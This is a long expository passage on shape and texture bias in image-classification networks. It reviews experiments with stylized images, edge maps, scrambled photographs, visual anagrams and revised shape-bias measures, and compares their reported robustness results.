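Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage. Joint training lowered this score from 76.7 to 69.3. The error fell for 13 kinds of damage and rose by about one point for the other two, zoom blur and changes in brightness.

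Training on stylized images alone gave a mean corruption error of 77.3 on this benchmark, slightly worse than ordinary training. The network made fewer errors than the ordinary one on noisy pictures (71.2 against 79.8 for Gaussian noise) but more on those with defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7) or JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8). Part of the higher error reflects the network's lower accuracy on undamaged photographs, which the score does not adjust for. Even so, the training that produced a shape bias of 81% gave a less robust network than joint training, which leaves texture informative in half of the pictures. Fine-tuning on photographs, where texture is again fully predictive, removed more than half of the improvement.

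### Separating shape bias from stylization

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the shape bias. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb surface texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. The title of their paper also claims that increasing shape bias "improves accuracy and robustness".

But stylization both makes texture uninformative and exposes the network to a wide variety of appearances. Many kinds of varied training data make networks more robust, whatever cue they use. To find out which effect mattered, Mummadi and colleagues looked for a way to raise shape bias without applying the styles of paintings.

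They converted photographs into edge maps, black-and-white pictures that show contours but no texture. They also made several intermediate kinds of image. Stylized edge maps have the style of a painting but no texture from the original photograph. They made blends by averaging each stylized edge map with the original photograph, pixel by pixel, which brings back the natural texture.

The experiments used 20 ImageNet categories and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. All the networks except the ordinary one were trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a combination that included photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so general ability could not explain differences in their accuracy on damaged ones. The table gives their answers on 100 conflict images and their average accuracy on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. The shape-bias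 column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
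| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged photographs. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. Blending in the photographs raised it by another seven, to the highest of all, but the number of shape answers fell from 55 to 22.

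Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They suggest that the best training images differ greatly from one another but stay close to natural photographs. Consistent with this, blends with very little or very much of the photograph worked less well. Styles taken from other photographs in the same dataset were nearly as effective as styles taken from paintings.

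Their description of the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs depends on the measure. The edge-map network gave more shape answers (46 against 34), but its shape-bias score is lower (75% against 94%) because it also gave more texture answers. Two reasonable readings of the same 100 images disagree, which is a reason for caution about the score. The argument against shape bias as the cause of robustness still holds on either reading. The edge-map network has a far higher score than the ordinary network but is less robust, and the blend has the lowest score of all the altered sets but is the most robust.

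When Mummadi and colleagues combined edge maps with photographs in training, the two kinds of image interfered with each other, so they gave errors on the edge maps just 1% of the weight. The networks could have learned to use shape only in line drawings, so they also tested them on real photographs that had been cut into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the local texture. On photographs that all the networks recognised intact, accuracy after shuffling was 41.9% for a network trained on photographs, 35.6% for one trained with stylized photographs and 28.4% for one trained with edge maps. The edge-map network thus depended most on how the parts of an object fit together, but this did not make it robust.

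The pattern held in larger experiments. With 200 categories, training on edge maps and then on stylized photographs produced more shape answers than training on stylized photographs alone (337 against 273, out of 880 images) but lower accuracy on damaged pictures (47.7% against 52.4%). With ResNet-50 and 20 categories, the blend matched stylized photographs in robustness (78.1% against 78.2%) but produced fewer shape answers (102 against 141, out of 400 images). Two other network designs gave similar results.

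The group also tested how much a network has to relearn to change its behaviour. They froze nearly all the weights of the network trained on ordinary photographs, then trained it on stylized images, adjusting only the settings that scale and shift the feature maps. This amounts to turning existing features up or down. Shape answers on 400 conflict images rose from 63 to 130, and texture answers on 100 images fell from 39 to 13. The same procedure with blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%.

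The ordinary network had therefore already learned features that respond to shape, but they had little effect on its outputs. Retraining on stylized images may work partly by changing how much the network relies on each cue it can already detect.

### Whether shape bias predicts robustness more generally

Mummadi and colleagues compared a handful of training sets, while Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods, without outside data. Some had learned from altered images, including Stylized-ImageNet. Others had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes calculated to fool the network. Keeping the design constant mattered because earlier studies had compared networks of different designs, and the design might have caused both shape bias and robustness.

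They compared each network's shape bias with its performance on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, damaged or unusually difficult photographs, unfamiliar depictions such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial attacks. Most clearly, networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with performance on unfamiliar depictions and no significant correlation with performance on the other groups. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on unfamiliar depictions and attacks.

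The link with unfamiliar depictions is unsurprising, because sketches and cartoons lack the textures of photographs and stylized ImageNet images were one of the three tests in this group. Gavrikov and Keuper also point out that correlations do not establish causation, and that their adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another. Shape bias could still help in combination with something else, but their results rule out using the shape-bias score as a general indicator of how well a network will handle new kinds of images.

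In 2024 Qiu, Kan and colleagues studied when shape helps in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They built a training set with 64 categories of animals and 64 of man-made objects. They trained one ResNet-50 on a version in which half of the pictures were edge maps or similar images that emphasise shape, and another on a version in which half were shuffled patches that preserve texture.

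The network trained towards shape averaged 45.6% accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage, against 41.3% for the network trained towards texture. It was well ahead on noise, snow and fog. The network trained towards texture did better on elastic distortion, which bends the picture, and on all four kinds of blur, scoring 50.8% against 44.2% on zoom blur. Qiu and colleagues explain that blurring and bending alter an object's contours more than its texture. They add that shuffled patches may simply resemble those kinds of damage more closely. The blur results agree with the weakness on blurred images that Geirhos and colleagues had found.

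The average advantage gives only limited support to the original claim, because Qiu and colleagues compared the two networks with each other and not with one trained on unaltered photographs. The result shows that emphasising shape was better than emphasising texture, but not that it was better than leaving the training set alone, the comparison in which the edge maps of Mummadi and colleagues failed.

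Which cue worked better also depended on the type of object. Networks identified 74% of the animals from texture alone and 69% from shape alone. For man-made objects, shape worked better, at 71% against 62% for texture. When the pictures were damaged, the gap for man-made objects widened, to 34% for shape and 19% for texture, while texture remained slightly better for animals. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the way people define the categories. A cup needs a certain form to function, whereas what makes an animal a cat is mostly internal.

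They also trained a network on stylized images for comparison. Its mean corruption error was 63.0, against 79.2 for ordinary training, with practically the same accuracy on clean photographs (84.1% and 84.3%). The benefit of stylization for robustness is therefore well supported, although the original explanation for it is not. AugMix, which applies random chains of simple edits such as rotations and colour changes, did better still, with an error of 61.3 and no use of paintings. Stylization had the highest accuracy on sketches of the methods tested, at 43.4% against 25.0% for ordinary training, but Qiu and colleagues consider this comparison slightly unfair because the paintings may have included sketch-like styles.

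### Teaching both cues

If texture is sometimes the better cue, a designer may not want to remove it. Li and colleagues made conflict images by giving one ImageNet photograph the texture of another, and then rewarded the network for recognising both. They gave each picture a label y that combines the label of the photograph that supplied the shape, y_s, with the label of the one that supplied the texture, y_t:

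y = γ·y_s + (1 − γ)·y_t

The group used γ = 0.8, so a picture of a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon was labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Setting γ to 1 would teach the network to use only shape, and setting it to 0 only texture. They created new pictures throughout training, so the network saw each photograph in more than one altered form.

Combined labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.5 percentage points, to 76.9%, and the larger ResNet-152's by 1.2 points, to 79.8%. Labelling the same kind of pictures by shape alone brought no similar gain. Combined labels also reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 75.0 to 67.5. On sketches, where texture is of little use, accuracy was 28.4% with combined labels, 27.9% with shape labels and 23.8% with ordinary training, so labelling partly by texture did not weaken the network's use of shape.

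Li and colleagues argue that some categories need both shape and texture. A lemon and an orange have much the same shape, so texture helps to distinguish them, while a trolleybus can carry any advertisement on its side, so its shape is more reliable. Their method has a different purpose from cue randomization, because texture still predicts part of the label and training still encourages the network to use it. This is useful if the designer wants accuracy, but it is a drawback if relying on texture will cause errors later.

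The group also applied the method to segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a category. Strong stylization would blur the boundaries between objects, so they reduced its strength α to 0.2 and gave shape 95% of the label's weight. On Pascal VOC 2012, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories, rose by 1.1 points to 77.6%. Doubling the length of ordinary training added only 0.2 points.

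### Shape bias without paintings

A network can become shape-biased without style transfer. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether convolutional networks have difficulty learning shape. One test used large letters made of many copies of a small letter, such as an H made of Fs, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers concluded that the texture bias came mainly from training on ImageNet, not from an inability to use shape.

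Networks rely on texture partly because of how developers crop the training photographs. They usually train ImageNet networks on random crops, which may contain as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat often shows plenty of fur but only a fragment of the outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue than texture. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in three other networks.

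They then kept the random crops and altered half of the training pictures in simple ways. Random noise by itself raised the shape bias to 30.7%, colour changes to 25.8% and blurring to 25.2%. Rotating the pictures had no effect. Noise, colour changes and blurring disturb an object's surface more than its outline, so they make texture less reliable without replacing it.

Colour changes, blur and noise together produced a shape bias of 36.1%. Requiring each crop to contain at least 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%, applying the edits to three quarters of the pictures raised it to 55.2%, and tripling the training time raised it to 62.2%. The network also named the correct shape for 38.3% of the conflict images, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training, so the higher score was not merely the result of fewer texture answers. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

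These gains came with a drop in ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Hermann and colleagues found that their networks and those trained on stylized images lost a similar amount of accuracy for a given increase in shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper later found the same trade-off across their 48 networks. One would expect accuracy to fall when a network gives less weight to texture, because texture predicts the class well in ImageNet.

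More recent work has looked for training data and image processing that produce shape bias without painted textures. Lu and colleagues (2025) modelled the sequence of training images on the development of human eyesight and report that the resulting networks are robust and rely on shape. Wolff and colleagues (2026) found that blurring images brings vision models' answers closer to people's. Although blurring images can increase a network's reliance on shape, the network that learned shape from sharply painted images was worse than an ordinary one at recognising blurred photographs.

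## Local and global shape in networks trained on stylized images

Stylization preserves small parts and edges as well as an object's overall form. A network that labels an image "cat" because of one ear can therefore have as high a shape bias as one that uses the whole animal. When ResNet-50 learned to ignore texture, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a "shape-based representation". Their conclusion assumes that a network that ignores texture must be using overall form.

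Local shape is the form of small parts and edges. Global shape, which some researchers call configural shape, is the arrangement of those parts in the whole object. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) illustrates the difference with a rabbit, whose ears alone may be enough to identify it but often are not.

Local shape is an untested cue in the experiments on stylized images. Stylization leaves it about as predictive as before, and on every conflict image it indicates the same category as global shape. In this respect it is like the watermark in the invented photographs of cats and elephants, except that local shape belongs to the object. A designer who only wants a network that elephant skin cannot mislead may therefore accept reliance on local shape, but it is the wrong cue if the network is meant to recognise how the parts fit together.

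### What ordinary networks do with shape

Networks trained only on ordinary images already use local shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that the networks had access to some local features of shape but "no sensitivity to the overall shape of an object". In one test, described in the group's later paper *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the researchers scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. This destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges.

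*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports experiments on photographs cut into squares and shuffled, which give a rough idea of how large the useful parts are. With a 3 × 3 grid, which cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 75 pixels wide, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy. With a 6 × 6 grid and pieces about 37 pixels wide, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The coarse grid had already broken up the object's layout, so most of the additional loss probably came from cutting through its parts. The network evidently relied on details that fit into a 75-pixel square but not into a 37-pixel one.

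Such details are not always so important. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe, including stronger augmentation, kept 62% of its accuracy with the finer grid.

### Scrambling the layout of a photograph

*Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of global shape called the Disrupted Structure Testbench (DiST). It contains 2,400 ImageNet photographs, each with two scrambled copies that keep the local detail but lose the layout.

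They made the copies by texture synthesis, which like style transfer works on the feature maps of an image network. For each pair of maps i and j, the method multiplies their values at every place x and adds up the products:

G_ij = Σ_x F_i(x) · F_j(x)

The table of these totals is the Gram matrix. It records which patterns occur together but not where. Suppose one map responds to dark circles and another to yellow rings, and their values at four places in a picture of an owl are (0, 3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 1). Their total is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If we move the owl's eye from the second place to the third, the values become (0, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 2, 1), and the total is still 7.

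The procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the new picture's Gram matrices match those of the photograph at several layers of the network. Each value in a feature map depends on a small region of the picture, so recognisable details such as eyes can survive, although they end up in the wrong places. Different starting noise produces a different scramble.

A network under test receives the original and both scrambled copies, and its task is to pick the odd one out. It does not name anything. The experimenters take its final-layer features for each picture, a list of numbers, and calculate the cosine distance between every two lists u and v:

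d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The network chooses the picture with the largest average distance from the other two, so it is right exactly when the two copies are closer to each other than either is to the original. Suppose the original is 0.5 from one copy and 0.6 from the other, and the copies are 0.3 apart. The averages are then 0.55 for the original and 0.40 and 0.45 for the copies, so the network is right. If the copies were 0.7 apart, their averages would be 0.60 and 0.65, and the network would choose one of them instead. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

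Wen and colleagues gave the same task to 32 people, who completed 16,800 trials. The three pictures appeared together for 800 milliseconds, and participants had another 1.2 seconds to choose the odd one out. They received no feedback. People could have succeeded by always choosing the natural photograph, so after every ten trials the experimenters added one in which the right answer was a scrambled picture, shown with a photograph and its mirror image. These extra trials did not count towards the score.

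The table lists the results alongside shape-bias scores. The scores for people and for the network trained on stylized images come from Geirhos and colleagues. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between any two of them. S, B and L indicate model size, in increasing order.

| Observer or network | Training | Shape bias | Odd-one-out accuracy |
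|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95.9% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized images | 81% | 52.6% |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | Labelled photographs | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B | Self-supervised (DINO) | – | 74.9% |
| ViT-B | Masked autoencoder | – | 93.7% |

The last two networks were trained without labels and have no classifier, so the conflict test cannot be run on them. One is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and it did better than people.

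### Why the network trained on stylized images did worse

After training on stylized images, ResNet-50 was almost 17 points less accurate than the ordinary network at identifying the intact photograph, which suggests that the training had not taught it to use the whole object. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that when every photograph has the style of a random painting, the useful features are those that stay recognisable in any style, and a single eye may be one of them. Texture synthesis also preserves eyes, so a network that relies on them will detect them in all three pictures and have little basis for telling the original from the copies.

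They supported this explanation with sensitivity maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel affects the network's output. For a picture of an owl, the map of a network trained with stylized images was concentrated on the eye. These maps only illustrate the explanation, since they come from a few pictures and do not show how the network combines the pixels.

The fall to 52.6% may instead have occurred because this network's features for photographs are worse in general. The test uses ordinary photographs, but the network had last trained on stylized images alone, and it classified photographs much less accurately than the ordinary network did. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs together with 100 stylized images per category, it scored 73.3%, slightly above the ordinary network. They used different software and settings to train it, so the small gain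 may not come from the stylized images.

It is therefore uncertain whether stylization makes a network less sensitive to layout. There is better evidence that shape bias can rise greatly without a comparable gain in sensitivity to layout. The vision transformers trained on labels also fit this pattern, since the largest of the three has the highest shape bias but a lower odd-one-out accuracy than the smallest.

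In the earlier shuffling test by Mummadi and colleagues, however, the network trained with stylized photographs lost somewhat more accuracy than the ordinary one. Stylized training may have made that network depend a little more on how the pieces fit together. But the cuts also damage the contours of parts, so a network that relies on those contours would lose accuracy too.

### Retraining on scrambled images

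Wen and colleagues then tried to teach global shape directly. They trained ResNet-50 on 2,000 categories, the 1,000 in ImageNet and a scrambled counterpart of each, so "owl" and "scrambled owl" were separate answers. Because a full scramble took almost a minute per picture, they used 100 pictures for each new category and stopped the synthesis after 10 steps instead of 100. For ordinary classification, they added the network's score for each category to its score for the scrambled counterpart.

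| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on stylized images | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 26.1% | 69.4% |
| Stylized | 78.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| Scrambled | 77.7% | 24.9% | 98.6% |
| Both | 77.8% | 52.2% | 98.7% |

Training on scrambled images nearly eliminated the errors on the odd-one-out task but did not help with stylized images. The network trained on both scrambled and stylized images did as well on each test as the network trained for that test alone. Wen and colleagues infer that resistance to changes of style and sensitivity to layout are separate abilities. If so, the conflict test measures resistance to changes of style, and a high score is weak evidence of sensitivity to layout.

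In a smaller trial with only ten categories, however, the same shortened scrambles raised accuracy on stylized images from 54.4% to 70.0%. Learning to reject scrambled images helped with changes of style there, so the two abilities may be less separate than they appeared in the larger experiment.

The network could have scored 98.6% without learning global shape, because the new training data contain a new cue. The same kind of synthesis produced every scrambled picture, so a network can separate "owl" from "scrambled owl" by any trace the synthesis leaves. The test pictures come from the full-length version of that procedure and may carry similar traces. Geirhos and colleagues had used different methods of style transfer for training and testing to avoid this problem. Wen and colleagues argue that their test is fair to networks trained on stylized images because it involves no style transfer,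 but that reasoning does not apply to networks trained on scrambled pictures.

Sensitivity maps for the retrained network covered most of the owl, not just its eye. The network may have learned the owl's layout, but it could also be responding to traces of synthesis spread over the whole picture. A better check would scramble the test images by a method unrelated to the synthesis.

Feature distance and classification measure different things, even in networks that were not trained on scrambled images. A network that recognises owls by their overall form might represent one scrambled copy as slightly like a sponge and the other as slightly like a carpet. The copies would then be far apart, and the network would fail the task even though its features distinguished both from an owl. Features may also record the layout without the classifier using it. Testing how networks classify rearranged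 objects avoids both problems.

### Rearranging the parts of an object

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the two halves. The resulting figures, which they called "Frankensteins", keep nearly all the right local features but in the wrong arrangement. They confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. A network that classifies by local shape would still label a Frankenstein bear as a bear.

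Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out weaknesses in the method in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and a plain black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. There is also no second animal for the network to recognise, so a network that still outputs "bear" may have detected the odd arrangement but had no better answer available.

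Doshi and colleagues solved this last problem with visual anagrams. A visual anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that shows one animal in one order and a different animal in another, for instance a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so any difference in a network's answers must come from how the pieces are arranged.

To make the pieces, the group used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. At each step, the model made one prediction that would bring the picture closer to the first animal, then rearranged the pieces and made another for the second animal. It moved the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first. After many steps, the pieces formed the first animal in one order and the second animal in the other. All the animals have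 a black paint texture on a grey background, so texture gives no clue to the species.

The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, and the share of such pairs is its configural shape score:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs

A network that ignored the arrangement completely would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could be right about one picture in every pair and still score zero. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. Suppressing texture alone cannot raise the score, whereas shape bias can rise just because a network gives fewer texture answers.

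Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs of anagram images. ResNet-50 identified both animals in 12 of the pairs, a score of 16.7%. Versions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on stylized images had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary versions but did little or no better on the anagrams. The black paint could have been an unfamiliar texture for many networks, but it should have affected these three less than most, since they had been trained on the styles of paintings. The researchers add that even low-scoring networks often recognised one picture of a pair, so the texture was probably not the cause of their low scores.

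This is stronger evidence than the odd-one-out result, because the networks had to name an animal and every picture showed one. It also doesn't depend on the claim that stylization makes networks worse at using layout. Across all 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The version of shape bias used in this comparison also counts how many shapes a network names correctly. A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking of networks.

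The group compared the networks' features as well as their answers. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces, through the final layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with the help of text, the pictures of the same animal became the more similar pair, and by the end shared pieces had no effect on similarity. EVA-CLIP named both animals in 77.8% of the pairs. Here, the feature distances and the networks' answers supported the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that Wen and colleagues' result is merely a product of their distance measure.

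### How much of the object counts as global

In a control run by Geirhos and colleagues, BagNets limited to 33-pixel patches did far worse on stylized images than ResNet-50. This is a serious argument against a purely local account, because it shows that stylized images require wider context than 33 pixels. But a feature can be wider than that without covering the object. The shuffling experiments suggest that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets much of its information from parts between about 37 and 75 pixels wide. If stylized training produced a network that relied on parts of that size, the network would outperform the BagNets and still be unaffected by how the head joins the body.

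The anagram test raises a similar question, because new local features appear where two pieces meet, and a network might use these instead of the whole arrangement. Doshi and colleagues checked this with the same BagNets, which named both animals in no more than 4 of the 72 pairs. This rules out features up to 33 pixels wide as an explanation for high scores. But each piece of an anagram is 64 pixels wide, so an elephant's head could extend over several pieces, and a network that recognised only the head could still get the pair right. A high score therefore shows that a network uses the arrangement of neighbouring parts, but it may not use the whole arrangement.

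Evidence from drawings is also mixed. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* compares the same 42 objects as photographs, drawings and more abstract sketches. People recognised all three kinds very well. Training VGG-16 on stylized images improved its recognition of the drawings but not the sketches, possibly because drawings preserve local contours more faithfully, while recognising a sketch depends more on the arrangement of its parts. However, other studies have found that stylized training improves accuracy on a larger set of sketches, so this result alone cannot show that such training teaches only local shape.

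### Which networks use the arrangement

On the anagrams, the best networks were transformers that had learned either from images alone or from images paired with text. SigLIP, trained to match images with their captions, named both animals in 77.8% of the pairs. A transformer of the same size trained on labelled photographs did so in 23.6%, although the two had similar accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%). The medium-sized version of DINOv2, which learned from images alone, scored 61.1%.

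Doshi and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 needs information from distant patches by restricting its attention. The score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, especially when they applied this restriction in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could use only the more distant ones. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the "distant" patches start a little over 28 pixels away, and many are still nearby on the animal.

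The paper attributes DINOv2's success to its training objective. The network must produce matching outputs for a small crop of a picture and a much larger view of it, which rewards relating parts to the whole. How a network encodes position also matters. Switching a label-trained transformer from absolute to relative patch positions raised its score from 23.6% to 51.4%.

The two studies disagree about masked autoencoders. Wen and colleagues found them better than people at spotting the intact photograph, and showed that a small added network could easily read the position of each patch from their features, even in deep layers. Doshi and colleagues think that training a network to fill in hidden pixels is not enough by itself to make it prioritize the arrangement of parts over the parts themselves. Both may be right, because a network's features can contain position information that a classifier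 doesn't use. It is also possible that a network trained to reconstruct pixels is unusually good at detecting traces of synthesis.

Networks can still learn global shape if they are trained on suitable data. *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* reports on networks trained with composite letters, in which either the small elements or their arrangement can indicate the answer. Networks trained on the arrangement learned it, and generalised well to rotated and resized figures and to new elements. When both cues were available, the arrangement dominated. The two cues are much harder to separate in photographs, because a rabbit's ears, for example, nearly always appear with the rest of its body, and stylization does not change that.

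## Whether the shape-bias score shows that a cue was removed

A high shape-bias score does not show which kind of shape a network uses, and it is uncertain evidence that the network uses shape of any kind more than it did before retraining. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue, so it rises when a network gives more shape answers or fewer texture answers. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. It names neither in the other 90%, yet its score is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%.

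In a test on 100 images by Mummadi and colleagues, training with stylized photographs raised the shape-bias score from 22% to 94%. Shape answers rose from 11 to 34, and texture answers fell from 39 to 2. The fall in texture answers alone would have raised the score to 85% (11/13), whereas the rise in shape answers alone would have raised it only to 47% (34/73).

A drop in texture answers is part of what the designer wanted, but it can happen either because the network has learned to ignore texture or because it can no longer recognize what is in the image. In this case, the number of images for which the network named neither cue rose from 50 to 64.

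Damaging a network can raise its shape-bias score. Kim and colleagues ran several ResNets at progressively lower numerical precision, from 32 bits per number down to 2. The networks became worse at classifying photographs, yet their shape bias on the standard test increased.

### Faults in the conflict images

The test assumes that each image contains two separate cues that are about equally easy to see. Kim and colleagues argue that many of the images meet neither condition. Style transfer represents texture by which patterns occur together, and those patterns can include pieces of outline. For example, the bottle texture came from a picture of many bottles, so it could carry the shape of a bottle into the conflict image.

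To check for such leaks, the group compared how well networks recognised each category in the conflict images, in silhouettes (which show only global shape) and in edge drawings (which show local shape). When networks recognised a category's shape well in the conflict images, they usually also recognised that category well in edge drawings. Performance on silhouettes predicted this poorly. These results fit the evidence that a network can do well on the test using local shape alone. Recognition of the textures also correlated with recognition of the pure shapes, which would not happen if the textures contained no shape.

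Style transfer has no setting that balances shape and texture. In one image, elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another a clock texture hides a bear. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* adds that the texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks use evidence from the whole image, so the texture category gains an advantage unrelated to the network's preference.

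People find the textures hard to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 22 participants to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with each other less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone gives the same answer, was 0.72 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If the answers were spread evenly over the 16 categories, these values would mean that two participants named the same shape about 74% of the time and the same texture about 33% of the time.

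These figures also cast doubt on the human score of 95.9%. People may have favoured shape, even when told to report the texture, because they could not identify many of the textures.

Another fault is that the test counts only 16 categories, while a network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000. If the network's best guess for a picture is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16. If the picture has the shape of a cat, the network then gets credit for recognising the shape. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 categories, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With only the 16 categories, the averages were 20% and 30%.

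The restriction therefore makes networks seem to recognise far more images than they do. Its effect on the shape-bias score is less consistent. The averages imply a score of 16% without the restriction and 40% with it, but ResNet-50 scores just under 20% without it and 22% with it. A low recognition rate is a problem in either case, because a score based on a quarter of the images may not represent the rest.

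### Scoring each cue by the rank of its label

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue in a separate picture. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, and collected 300 images of each. To make a shape picture, software cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it takes patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them.

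Both cues are much easier to recognise in these pictures. People correctly named 99% of the shapes (kappa 0.98) and 87% of the textures (kappa 0.79). Convolutional networks choosing among all 1,000 categories averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

The new score takes account of near misses. For each picture, the network ranks all its categories, and if the right one is in place r, the picture earns 1/r. The average over N pictures is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

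shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_shape

texture sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_texture

A right label ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01, whereas ordinary accuracy counts both as wrong. Suppose a network ranks the right label 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th on four shape pictures. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 4, or about 0.46. If it ranks the right label 1st, 1st, 2nd and 5th on four texture pictures, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.68.

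Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities, which gives 0.41 here. If retraining improved the shape ranks to 1, 1, 2 and 4, shape sensitivity would rise to 0.69 and the preference to 0.50. If retraining left the shape ranks alone but worsened the texture ranks to 2, 2, 4 and 10, texture sensitivity would fall to 0.34 and the preference would rise further, to 0.58. Like the shape-bias score, the preference can rise for either reason, but the two sensitivities show which one changed.

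The table shows the results of both tests for five versions of ResNet-50. Mixed augmentation blends pairs of photographs and pastes pieces of one into another, and the table includes one of eight such recipes. The adversarially trained network is the one of its kind that was trained on the largest distortions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias, original test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, new test |
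|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.50 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 36.6% | 0.725 | 0.514 | 0.59 |
| The same, then photographs only | 22.9% | 0.680 | 0.537 | 0.56 |
| Mixed augmentation | 20.5% | 0.831 | 0.674 | 0.55 |
| Strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.46 |

Training on photographs and stylized images together made the network considerably better at recognising shapes and slightly worse at recognising textures, so the higher score on the original test reflects a real gain in this case. Fine-tuning on photographs returned that score almost to its starting point, although the network kept about 70% of its gain in shape sensitivity. Mixed augmentation improved recognition of both cues, but the score on the original test fell slightly.

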